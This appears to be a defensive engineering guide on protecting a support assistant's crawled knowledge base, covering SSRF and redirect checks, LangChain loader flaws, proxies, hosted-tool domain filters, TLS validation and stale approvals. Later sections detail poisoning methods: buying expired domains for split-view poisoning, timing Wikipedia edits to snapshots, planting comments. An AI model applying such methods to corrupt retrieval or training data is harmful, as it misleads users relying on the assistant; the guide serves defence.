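The checks will also block some genuine pages. If Acme moves its manual to `www.acme.example/docs/`, the crawler will refuse the redirect, and the stored copy will not be updated until the entry's owner approves the new address. Approving such moves automatically would let anyone who can create a redirect on an approved site add to the list.

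### Server-side request forgery

The crawler refuses private addresses to guard against a different attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, says that a server typically has broader access than an external client. A crawler inside the company's network may open staff-only pages. On a cloud machine, it may also reach 169.254.169.254, where the cloud provider gives programs their settings and sometimes their credentials. A forum member can't reach that address on the company's machine but can post a link to it for the crawler to follow.

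In many applications, the attacker never sees the reply to a forged request. But a RAG pipeline may store the reply as a passage, and the assistant could then repeat it to any customer who asks a related question.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes SSRF in its list of ten major risks to web applications. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) explains that SSRF joined the list because it came first in a community survey, and reports a relatively low incidence but above-average potential for exploitation and harm. But Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) takes SSRF's place on the list partly as a sign of how common the flaw is.

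Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces OWASP's advice to check the scheme, port and destination against an allowlist. OWASP warns against relying on a list of forbidden addresses, because attackers have ready-made ways round it. For example, 2130706433 and 0x7f.0.0.1 both mean 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address. A filter for forbidden addresses has to recognise every such spelling, whereas an allowlist of host names refuses them all because none is on it. OWASP also advises disabling redirects, but this is hard for a crawler because publishers move their pages. Checking each redirect is a practical substitute.

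Someone who controls an approved domain's DNS records, which translate names into addresses, can point its host name to an internal address, even between the crawler's check and its fetch. *SSRF defense in depth*, a post by the security vendor UnveilTech, describes a DNS server that returns a public address at the first lookup and the internal address 169.254.169.254 at the second. The crawler should therefore connect to the address it has already checked. Whether this preserves the host name that TLS needs depends on the software. The download tool curl can connect to a fixed address and still check the certificate against the original name, although UnveilTech objects that connecting to a stored address loses that name.

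The attack only works if the attacker controls an approved domain's DNS. With a reviewed list of 40 domains, that should be much rarer than a bad link in a forum post.

### Two flaws in LangChain's crawler

LangChain, a widely used open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, had two of these errors in RecursiveUrlLoader, a crawler in its JavaScript package that starts from one URL and follows the links it finds. LangChain intended a default setting to keep the crawler on the starting site. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), the code only tested whether each new URL began with the same text as the starting one, so a crawl of `example.com` would also accept `example.com.attacker.com`. The crawler also did not check for private addresses, so it would fetch cloud metadata services and localhost, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026). LangChain fixed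 both problems in version 1.1.14.

Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) described a way around the fix. The loader checked the first URL but not the redirects that the underlying fetch function then followed. A harmless-looking public page could still send the crawler to an internal address, so operators need a release later than 1.1.14.

An operator who patches flaws in order of severity score could fix the first one too late. The official record, MITRE's *@langchain/community affected by SSRF Bypass in RecursiveUrlLoader via insufficient URL origin validation* (2026), rates it 4.1 out of 10 and lists no effect on integrity (whether an attacker can alter data). That rating makes sense if the worst outcome is that someone reads an internal page, but in a crawled knowledge base the same flaw lets an attacker's page in as approved text.

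The advisories don't report that anyone used either flaw to poison a knowledge base. But they show that a popular loader's default setting can fail to keep a crawler on approved sites, which an allowlist depends on, so an operator should test the loader rather than rely on the setting's name.

### Other gaps, and what the logs show

Some gaps come from the list itself. For example, an entry that includes all subdomains of a shared hosting service lets in pages like the fake airline support sites on Cloudflare. Browser makers use the Public Suffix List, a public file that names many hosting services, to tell where one owner's domain ends and another's begins. The crawler can refuse to load any entry that includes the subdomains of a name in that file.

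An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address given in the link. Many sites use these pages to count clicks, and an attacker can use one on an approved site to send the crawler to an unapproved page. Checking every redirect against the approved list prevents this, but the pipeline should also store the final URL with the passage. If it stores only the first URL and the check misses a redirect, the attacker's text will appear to come from the approved site.

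Approved pages can also contain text from elsewhere. A crawler that downloads only the HTML usually misses comment widgets and adverts that other companies supply, but a crawler that runs a page's scripts, as a browser does, will load them. For example, the hosted crawler on Amazon's Bedrock service renders JavaScript and can wait for content that loads late, according to AWS's documentation, *Web Crawler*. A company that runs its own browser-based crawler can apply the host check to every request the browser makes and discard text from frames on other hosts. Some pages won't display without third-party scripts, so the company may need a separate list of hosts that can supply scripts but not passages. If the publisher's server inserts the outside text before sending the page, no URL check will detect it.

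To find these errors, the crawler has to log the URL it requested, the page that linked to it, the list entry the URL matched, the address it connected to and every redirect.

| Error | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The check compares only the start of the URL | Accepted hosts that consist of an approved name followed by another domain |
| An entry covers a shared hosting service | Many unrelated subdomains accepted under one entry |
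| The crawler follows redirects unchecked | A final host that differs from the requested host and isn't on the list |
| A name resolves differently at the fetch | A connection to an address that the check never saw |
| An approved page loads outside content | Requests to unlisted hosts while the browser loads the page |

*CWE 918* recommends alerts for requests to blocked destinations. For a crawler, an alert at every refusal would be useless, because ordinary pages link to unlisted sites all the time. Refused redirects and refused requests to private addresses are rarer and should trigger alerts. After each crawl, someone should also compare the hosts the crawler accepted with the list. With 40 domains this takes a few minutes, and any host not on the list means the check has a bug.

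### Adding an outbound proxy

The LangChain flaws show how the crawler's own check can fail. A company can add a second check by sending all the crawler's internet requests through a separate server, called an outbound proxy. If the proxy denies by default, it refuses every host that isn't on its list.

A proxy catches mistakes in the crawler's code. If a loader follows a redirect to an unapproved site without checking it, the proxy can still block the request. It can also block requests from an embedded browser or a library added later. If the proxy also looks up the host name and connects to the address it checked, a DNS change between the check and the fetch can't send the request to a different address.

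However, a proxy can't replace the check in the crawler. With HTTPS, the crawler requests a connection to a host through the proxy, and everything after that is encrypted. The proxy therefore receives the host name, `docs.acme.example`, but not the path, `/manual/`, so it can't keep the crawler on one board of a forum. It could decrypt the traffic, but then it would also have to take over the certificate checks. The proxy must also allow every host that supplies third-party scripts, so its list will be longer than the list of approved sources.

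| | Check in the crawler | Outbound proxy that denies by default |
|---|---|---|
| Can limit the crawler to a path | Yes | Not for HTTPS, unless it decrypts the traffic |
| Covers redirects | Only if the code checks each one | Yes, by host |
| Covers requests by browsers and other libraries | Only if the developer adds the check to each | Yes, if they have no other way out |
| Main cost | Code to write and test | A server to run and a second list to keep in step |

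A proxy is useful only if the crawler can't bypass it. Software often sends requests for internal addresses directly, and different parts of one program may use different proxy settings. For example, Anthropic describes three parts of its Claude desktop product that connect to the network but don't all find the proxy in the same way. A firewall should therefore block every outgoing connection from the crawler's machine except the one to the proxy. An administrator can test this by switching off the proxy settings on that machine and checking that neither an unlisted site nor an internal address will open.

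The support company should use both checks and generate both lists from the same file, so that each approval or removal reaches them together. The company can then use the proxy's log to test the crawler, because the crawler should already have refused any host that the proxy refuses.

### Domain filters in hosted tools

A company's proxy cannot control searches that an AI provider runs on its own servers. Anthropic says the web search in its desktop app works this way by default. A company that uses hosted search or a hosted crawler therefore relies on the provider's domain filter. Some filters apply to search results and others to fetches.

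OpenAI's *Web search* describes a filter that limits search results to up to 100 allowed domains or excludes up to 100 blocked ones, including their subdomains. Reasoning models can also open pages during a search, so an operator should check which pages the model used as well as the search results. The `sources` field lists every URL the model consulted. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that blocked domains appeared in that field in 13 of 213 tests. The report is unconfirmed, but an operator can easily repeat the test with an allowlist and count the sources that aren't on it.

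Anthropic has separate tools for searching and fetching, each with its own filter. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a list that restricts which sites' results reach the model. *Web fetch tool* lists an error that the fetch tool returns when its filter blocks a URL. The fetch tool also refuses any URL that hasn't appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or an earlier search result. This stops the model from fetching addresses it invents, but a customer can still paste a URL into the conversation.

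According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry in the search filter can include a path, but an entry in the fetch filter that includes one never matches anything. On an allowlist this fails safely, because the tool fetches nothing under that entry, but on a blocklist the entry blocks nothing. If the support company approved only one board of its forum, the search filter could enforce that, but the fetch filter could only allow the whole forum or none of it.

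Hosted crawlers are closer to the support company's own system because they fill a knowledge base in advance. AWS's *Crawl web pages for your knowledge base* covers an older Bedrock crawler, still in preview, that operators can limit to the starting URL's path, its host, or its domain with all subdomains. These limits apply only to web pages. If a page links to a PDF or another supported file type, the crawler fetches the file even from a different domain, unless the operator has excluded that file type. A forum member could therefore add a document from any website by linking to it. Excluding PDFs would prevent this for that format, but would also remove the vendors' PDF manuals.

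The newer Bedrock crawler has a setting for linked files and can restrict a crawl to URLs that match given patterns. Both crawlers use regular expressions for these patterns. An unescaped dot matches any character, so a pattern containing `docs.acme.example` would also match `docsxacme.example`. Operators should escape the dots, as AWS does in its example inclusion patterns. Each data source takes at most ten starting URLs, so the support company would need at least four data sources for its 40 domains.

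Google Cloud lets the operator of a website data store choose which URL patterns Google should crawl and index. Basic search allows up to 50 patterns to include and 50 to exclude, while advanced indexing allows up to 500 of each. Google Cloud's *Create a search data store* explains that exclusions take priority, so an operator who includes `example.com/docs/*` but excludes `example.com` will index nothing.

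| Tool | What the filter applies to | Can it limit a site to one path? | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Search results | The list takes domains | Whether `sources` contains unlisted domains |
| Anthropic web search | Search results | Yes | Whether an entry lets in subdomains that strangers control |
| Anthropic web fetch | Fetches | No | Whether any entry includes a path |
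| Bedrock crawler (older, in preview) | Fetches of pages, but not of linked documents | Yes, for pages | A link to a PDF on an unlisted site |
| Bedrock crawler (newer) | Fetches | Yes | The same link, with the attachment switch on and off |
| Google website data store | Crawling and indexing | Yes | Whether an exclusion cancels an inclusion |

The hosted crawlers also limit whose sites an operator can crawl. AWS customers may crawl only their own pages or pages they are authorised to crawl. For advanced indexing, Google Cloud's *Verify website domains* requires the operator to prove ownership of each domain or get its owner's approval. The support company could easily prove ownership of its own site, but it would need approval from each of its 11 vendors. Google's verification also covers the whole domain, even if the operator wants only the manual, so the operator still needs URL patterns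 to exclude the forum.

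## Validating TLS certificates

The address checks control which host the crawler contacts, but an attacker on the network path can still respond in the vendor's place. TLS, the protocol behind `https://`, prevents this only if the crawler validates the server's certificate. Several common crawling tools leave that validation off.

### What the crawler checks

When the crawler connects to `docs.acme.example`, the server sends a certificate containing its host name, a public key, a start date, an end date and a signature. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser and operating system makers trust to issue certificates. The crawler should then check five things.

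1. **The chain.** Authorities keep their main keys offline and sign websites' certificates with intermediate ones. The crawler follows the signatures from Acme's certificate through the intermediate to a root certificate in its trust store, a list kept on its own machine. A self-signed certificate fails here, because anyone can make one.
2. **The name.** The certificate must cover the host the crawler asked for. A wildcard such as `*.acme.example` covers `docs.acme.example` but not `eu.docs.acme.example`. Without this check, an attacker could use a genuine certificate for a domain of their own.
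3. **The dates.** The current time must fall between the two dates, so the crawler's clock has to be right.
4. **Revocation.** An authority can cancel a certificate early, for example after someone steals its key. This is the weakest of the five checks. Many HTTP libraries skip it by default, and software that does ask about revocation often carries on when it gets no answer. An attacker on the path can block the answer.
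5. **The key.** Certificates are public, so an attacker can copy Acme's. The server therefore has to sign data from this particular connection with the matching private key, which a copy of the certificate doesn't contain.

After that, each side encrypts what it sends and detects any change to what it receives, so an attacker on the path can cut the connection but can't edit the page.

### What an attacker can do when the checks are off

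If the support company's crawler accepts any certificate, an attacker who has taken over a router at its hosting provider can answer the request for `docs.acme.example` with a newly made certificate. The attacker can then fetch Acme's pages from the real server over a separate connection, change only the refund number and pass the pages to the crawler. The crawler's log will show the right host, an approved path and `https`.

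That router also carries the crawler's traffic to the other 39 domains. The attacker can alter pages from all 12 tier 1 sites, the only ones the assistant uses for telephone numbers, without breaking into any of them.

Plain HTTP is even easier to tamper with, because there is no certificate to fake. A crawler that validates every certificate is still exposed if its scheme check misses a link or redirect to an `http://` address. Scrapy's *Security*, a documentation page for a popular Python crawler, shows how to disable the components that handle `http` and `ftp`, so that those requests fail. But a rule about `http` can miss other schemes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84366*, Scrapy before version 2.17.0 by default used plain HTTP to request `s3://` addresses, which point to files in Amazon's cloud storage. An attacker on the network path could read and change the files. This matters to an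 operator whose vendor delivers its manuals through a storage bucket.

Attacks on the network path are probably rarer than the others. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) excludes tampering with unencrypted traffic, which it describes as more sophisticated than buying expired domains. It notes that such tampering would only have made the attacks it studied more successful. Opening a forum account is also much easier than taking over a router. But validation usually takes one line of configuration and protects every approved source.

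### Which tools validate by default

Scrapy does not validate TLS certificates by default. According to its security page, this lets crawlers reach the many otherwise acceptable sites whose certificates are expired, self-signed or misconfigured. The default suits someone collecting prices from thousands of unknown shops, but a company with 40 approved domains can ask a publisher to fix a certificate.

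The setting to change is `DOWNLOAD_VERIFY_CERTIFICATES`, which Scrapy introduced in version 2.15.0 on 9 April 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026). Earlier versions didn't verify certificates by default either. Scrapy's *contextfactory.py*, from version 2.14.1, labels its standard component for HTTPS connections as non-verifying. In those versions, developers had to select `BrowserLikeContextFactory` instead. The new setting has no effect in older versions, and Scrapy gives no warning about settings it doesn't recognise. Third-party download handlers may also ignore the new setting.

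Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler for large collections, has a similar switch, `http.tls.certificates.check`. It is set to false in the configuration file for version 1.17, released in July 2020, which also notes that some protocol plugins don't support it. Version 1.23 was released on 8 September (Apache Nutch, *Nutch 1.23 Release*, 2026), so an operator should check the value in the installed version.

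The Nutch developers knew about the missing checks. Kabir's *TrustManager methods do not have certificate validation logic* reported that the certificate check in one plugin did nothing, and the project closed the report as "Not A Problem". This is defensible for a general web crawl, but Apache Nutch's *NUTCH-2648*, the request for a central switch, pointed out that someone running a broad crawl might want to skip sites with invalid certificates because such certificates can be a sign of low quality.

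Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler designed to supply text to language models, also appears to ignore certificate errors. *1.浏览器配置*, an unofficial Chinese copy of its documentation, lists the default for `ignore_https_errors` as True. Funnelback, a commercial search product, has the least strict default. It trusts every certificate and ignores the host name, which may allow server spoofing, according to Squiz's *crawler.sslTrustEveryone*.

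General-purpose download tools are stricter; curl, for example, has verified certificates by default since 2002. In a post summarised in *disabling cert checks* (Bonhomme, 2025), curl's developer, Daniel Stenberg, lists the usual reasons why developers turn such checks off: a test environment that doesn't match the live one, an outdated trust store or an expired certificate. The change then often stays in the code. Where the code uses Python's `requests` library, a search for `verify=False` will find it. OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks* gives this setting as its example of incorrect code.

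| Tool | Version or date | Validates by default? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapy | 2.15, April 2026 | No | `DOWNLOAD_VERIFY_CERTIFICATES = True` turns it on |
| Apache Nutch | 1.17, July 2020 | No | `http.tls.certificates.check` set to true turns it on, in plugins that support it |
| Crawl4AI | Undated, unofficial copy | No | `ignore_https_errors=False` turns it on |
| Funnelback | Undated | No | `crawler.sslTrustEveryone=false` turns it on |
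| Browserbase (hosted browsers) | Undated | Yes | An invalid certificate makes the request fail |
| curl | Since 2002 | Yes | `--insecure` turns it off |
| Python `requests` | Long-standing | Yes | `verify=False` turns it off |

Browserbase's *Certificate Validation* shows an example of the error that should appear in the logs when a certificate check fails, `ERR_CERT_DATE_INVALID` followed by the URL. Other tools have their own settings for certificate checks, such as `sslTrustLevel` in the archiving crawler Heritrix, `skipTlsVerification` in the hosted crawler Firecrawl and `ignoreHTTPSErrors` in the browser-automation tool Playwright. Defaults change between versions, and a wrapper around a tool can override them, so testing the finished crawler is more reliable than consulting a table of defaults.

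### What a valid certificate doesn't prove

A certificate shows control of a domain, so it does not protect against a hacked or dishonest publisher. It also does not show that the domain still has the owner the reviewer approved. Researchers who bought lapsed domains obtained valid certificates for them.

Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company whose servers pass pages on to visitors. The crawler's secure connection ends at the network's server. Some publishers leave the connection between that server and their own unencrypted, and the crawler can't detect this.

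The authority can also issue a certificate to the wrong person. For most certificates, it carries out only domain validation, which tests whether the applicant controls the domain. A common method works like this:

1. The applicant asks for a certificate for `docs.acme.example`.
2. The authority replies with a random token.
3. The applicant puts the token in a file at a set address on that host.
4. The authority fetches the file and issues the certificate if the token is there.

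The authority usually starts that fetch over plain HTTP, because a site applying for its first certificate doesn't have one yet. Anyone who can divert the authority's request to their own machine can therefore pass the test.

One way to divert traffic is a route hijack. Internet providers use a system called BGP to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and many accept these announcements with little checking. An attacker who announces somebody else's block can receive the traffic meant for it.

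Attackers did this on 3 February 2022 to steal from customers of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service. KLAYswap's website loaded a script from Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. The attackers hijacked routes to Kakao's servers and used the diverted traffic to obtain a valid certificate for Kakao's developer site from the authority ZeroSSL. They then served an altered script that sent customers' transfers to the attackers. About 325 customers lost some $1.9 million. The attackers did not have to break into KLAYswap or Kakao. The customers' browsers accepted the certificate as valid, and a crawler with every check switched on would have stored whatever the attackers served.

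Such an attack takes far more skill than posting on a forum, and the attackers in this case had a large sum to gain. Someone who can hijack routes is unlikely to bother planting a false refund number for one software company, but might plant a false telephone number for a bank.

### How authorities and publishers limit wrong certificates

Authorities now repeat the domain check from several places. A hijack often affects only part of the internet, so a request from Frankfurt may reach the attacker while one from Singapore reaches the real server. If the results differ, the authority refuses the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began doing this in 2020. Industry rules have required it of all publicly trusted authorities since September 2025, with at least two remote locations at first and five from December 2026. A hijack that spreads across the whole internet can still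 pass the check from every location.

Certificate Transparency helps publishers discover when a certificate has been wrongly issued for their domain. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack proof of this. Acme can subscribe to a monitoring service that reports each new certificate for its domain. Most crawlers don't check for the proof, but the support company can watch the logs for its 12 tier 1 domains. An alert would probably have come too late for KLAYswap's customers, because the attackers used their certificate within hours. Quarantining new text for a day or two gives a knowledge base's operators more time to respond to an alert.

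A publisher can also add a CAA record to its DNS, which names the only authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. This cuts the number of authorities an attacker could try from dozens to one or two, but the attacker can still apply to a permitted one. A newer form of the record prevents this by also naming the publisher's account at the authority. The record is an instruction to authorities and doesn't help a crawler validate a certificate, but an operator can still ask its most important publishers to add one, starting with the company's own site.

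### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates, adopted a schedule of reductions. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records that 25 of 30 certificate issuers voted in favour and five abstained. *shorter certificates are coming* (Helme) lists the maximum lifetimes.

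| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Certificates from just before the first change can stay valid until April 2027, so a crawler will still meet some with the old lifetime.

The same ballot also shortens the period during which a certificate authority may reuse a successful domain check to issue later certificates. According to *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), this period falls from 398 days to 10. The current limit is 200 days (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). At present, someone who passed the check once could get another certificate 200 days later and use it for 200 more, even if the domain had changed hands in the meantime. The final rules will reduce this total from 400 days to 57.

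Limiting certificates to 47 days mainly helps against stolen keys and certificates left over from a domain's previous owners. It would not have stopped the KLAYswap attackers, who finished in an afternoon, and the buyer of a lapsed domain can get a new certificate whenever the old one expires.

With shorter certificate lifetimes, a crawler depends on more renewals that can go wrong. If each of the support company's 40 domains has one certificate and uses its full lifetime, the publishers will renew about 37 times a year in total under the 398-day limit and about 311 times under the 47-day limit. Publishers who renew by hand will miss dates more often, though those who automate renewal may hardly notice the difference. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained because it feared that websites without automated renewal might give up certificates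 and go back to HTTP. The crawler would then have to refuse those sites.

### Pinning certificates

The support company could also pin Acme's key, which means recording the current key and refusing any other, even one certified by a trusted authority. Pinning would stop a hijacker with a wrongly issued certificate, which none of the five ordinary checks does.

Pins break when publishers change their keys, which they do without telling crawler operators. Many automated systems create a new key at every renewal, so pins on 40 domains could break up to 311 times a year under the 47-day limit. Someone would have to check whether each new key was genuine, and after a few dozen harmless alarms would probably approve every key without looking. Websites that pinned their own keys also had problems. In 2016, Smashing Magazine replaced an expiring certificate and locked out readers whose browsers still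 held the old pin. Chrome later dropped support for this kind of pinning.

Pinning makes sense for the company's own website, where the same organisation controls both the key and the crawler and can store a backup pin before each change. For the 11 vendors in tier 1, a less strict check is to record which authority usually issues each certificate, since publishers change authorities much less often than keys. If a vendor switches authority, the crawler can hold back the new pages until someone has compared them with a copy fetched over another network. An attacker who obtains a certificate from the usual authority would still pass this check.

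### What to do when a check fails

The crawler must not store a page from a connection that failed validation. Some developers add a fallback that retries without validation. This defeats the purpose of the check, because an attacker can make any connection fail and then wait for the retry.

It is worth retrying with the check still on, since many failures last only minutes. If the retries fail as well, the assistant can go on using the last copy that the crawler fetched over a valid connection. This does little harm for a manual that changes twice a year, but it lets an attacker who can't alter a page keep an old version in use by blocking every update. If Acme has withdrawn a telephone number because scammers have taken it over, an old copy that still lists it is dangerous. The company should therefore set a maximum age for copies it can't refresh, perhaps two weeks for contact and payment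 details and three months for how-to pages. After that, the assistant should say that it has no current answer.

Alerts should depend on the cause of the failure and on how many sites show it. An expired certificate on one site is almost always due to neglect. Certificates from the same unknown authority on several unrelated sites suggest a problem with the crawler or its network.

To illustrate the sorting with invented numbers, suppose the company's crawler makes 10,000 fetches in a day and 40 fail while setting up the secure connection.

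| Cause in the log | Fetches | What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection timed out or dropped | 17 | Nine busy servers | Retries an hour later, and 15 succeed |
| Certificate expired | 12 | One trade magazine missed its renewal yesterday | Keeps the old copies, tells the publisher and retries daily |
| Intermediate certificate missing | 6 | One training firm's server sends an incomplete chain | Gets the intermediate from the authority, adds it to the crawler's configuration and tells the firm |
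| Wrong host name | 3 | One publisher has moved to a new host | Keeps the old copies until the entry's owner confirms the move |
| Unknown authority | 2 | Two unrelated tier 1 vendors, within the same ten minutes | Alerts staff at once and fetches both pages from another network |

A missing intermediate certificate confuses many developers because the site opens normally in a browser. Browsers often find the certificate themselves, but most crawlers don't. Developers who see the site load in a browser tend to conclude that the crawler's check is broken and turn it off.

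The last row has the fewest fetches but needs attention first. If the other network receives the vendors' usual certificates, something on the crawler's network path is replacing them. It may be an attacker or a new company firewall that decrypts traffic to inspect it. If both networks receive the strange certificates, the company should contact the vendors through a channel it already trusts.

With validation switched off, the 17 timeouts would still have happened, but the crawler would have stored the other 23 pages, of which 21 were probably harmless. Validation therefore left 21 pages slightly out of date that day, about 0.2% of fetches, and kept out two pages that might have carried a false telephone number.

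### Testing the crawler

A short test shows whether the finished crawler validates certificates. The public test site badssl.com has hosts with deliberate faults, and the company can add them to the approved list of a test copy of its system.

| Host | Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| `expired.badssl.com` | The end date has passed | Certificate error, nothing stored |
| `self-signed.badssl.com` | No authority signed the certificate | Certificate error, nothing stored |
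| `wrong.host.badssl.com` | The certificate is for another name | Certificate error, nothing stored |
| `revoked.badssl.com` | The authority has cancelled the certificate | Many crawlers will store the page, which shows that they don't check revocation |
| `badssl.com` | None | Page stored |

The last host is included because a crawler that can't reach the internet would pass the other tests. For each failure, the tester should read the reason in the log and search the knowledge base for the page's text. If the allowlist or the proxy refused the host, the certificate check never ran. A certificate can also fail for a reason other than the one being tested, for instance when the certificate for the wrong-name test has expired. A company that wants to automate the test can set up its own faulty hosts to control what is wrong with each.

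The test should cover every part of the pipeline that makes its own connections, such as an embedded browser or a separate PDF downloader, because each may have its own certificate setting. The company should repeat the test after every upgrade.

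## Rechecking sources after approval

Approvals go out of date because domains lapse, businesses change hands and people edit pages. A crawler can pass every address and certificate check and still store a manual that no longer belongs to Acme, or that has changed since the reviewer read it eleven months ago.

### How an approval goes stale

Domain registrations run for a fixed period, often a year, and some buyers specialise in registering names as soon as the previous holder drops them, a practice called dropcatching. Infoblox, which sells DNS security, counted around 65,000 such registrations a day in the first half of 2026. ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers* reports that these made up nearly one in five newly observed domains, and that security products may treat a re-registered name more favourably than a new one. Legitimate businesses also buy used names, so the count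 is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

The buyer of a lapsed domain can also receive email meant for the previous holder. *Used domain names are valuable*, from SIDN, the registry for .nl names, warns that the new holder can sometimes use this email to reset passwords on the previous holder's accounts. Suppose one of Acme's engineers joined the support forum with an email address at a domain that Acme later dropped. Whoever buys the domain may be able to take over the account and post as the engineer, even though the forum still has the same owner.

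A source can also change hands without lapsing. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attacker who bought the company behind a popular WordPress plugin and then published versions with a backdoor. An intruder who gets into a publisher's account at its registrar, the firm that manages the registration, can redirect the domain while the publisher is still paying for it. For this reason, *Domijn* (2026), a study of domain takeovers, calls the registrar's web portal a crucial element of a domain's security. Similarly, if Acme closes its account at a hosting service but leaves `docs.acme.example` pointing there, another customer of the service may be able to take over that subdomain.

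Sometimes a site's owner stays the same but starts working against crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a public feed of text that looks like technical documentation or source code but contains deliberate errors. A site owner can set the web server to forward certain requests to the feed and return its text. The feed's makers aim to corrupt training data, but a support assistant's crawler would also store the text if its requests matched the owner's forwarding rule.

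### Expired domains in image datasets

Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated split-view poisoning on training data rather than on a knowledge base. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, publishers of large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone training a model on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. If a domain on the list has lapsed and been bought by someone else, the new owner controls which picture is downloaded.

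The researchers counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, all failed to find it. They then checked which of these domains were for sale. The table gives some of their results.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
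| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and by then an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

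To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They obtained certificates for all the domains, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged who sent it. Over six months, after filtering out ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

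"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports tests on the researchers' own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model mislabel a chosen picture for 60% of the targets tested. A second attack, meant to get harmless pictures flagged as unsafe, worked for 90% of targets.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. Two more domains had new registration dates because their owners had let them lapse and bought them back.

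An attacker needs to control far fewer domains to influence a small knowledge base. The support company has approved 40 domains, and anyone who buys one after its registration lapses can publish any number of pages under the approved path. The domain may cost no more than an ordinary registration fee.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker can carry out frontrunning poisoning without owning the site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and publishes snapshots instead. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an article contains a false edit when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

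The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes its start time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the program copied an article six hours into its last run, it will probably copy it at the same point in the next one. Most predictions were right to within half an hour. Allowing another half hour for uncertainty about when the earlier copy was made, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the right moment. About 32% of the edits that Wikipedia's editors reversed stayed up for longer than an hour.

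The attacker has to make the edit early enough to be in the snapshot but late enough that it is unlikely to be removed before the program arrives. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, largely because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

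The team made no edits, so these are estimates from edit histories. Bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but someone who only wants to alter one article can try again at every snapshot.

### Hashes, and what researchers have measured since

The paper's defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The publisher lists each image's hash, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. By the final version of the paper, six datasets had added hashes, including CC-3M and LAION-400M. Three datasets released after the first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, lacked them.

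Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The others had changed, often because a site had resized or re-encoded them. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

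The closest later measurement of lapsed approvals comes from Maven Central, a public store of Java components. Publishers there prove once that they control a domain and can then publish under its name indefinitely. An allowlist that nobody rechecks works the same way. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that by March 2026, the domain registration behind 4,842 of the store's 31,853 publisher names (15%) had ended since the proof. For 214 of those names, new versions of components appeared after somebody had registered the domain again. The researchers did not inspect these versions, so they can't say whether any were malicious. Website certificates expire on their own, and only about 2.7% of those for new domains were stale.

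On AI data itself, recent work has turned to text that strangers add to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They then simulated planting comments and passing the pages through a standard cleaning pipeline. The text extractor kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the later filters, so

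0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

and an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time.
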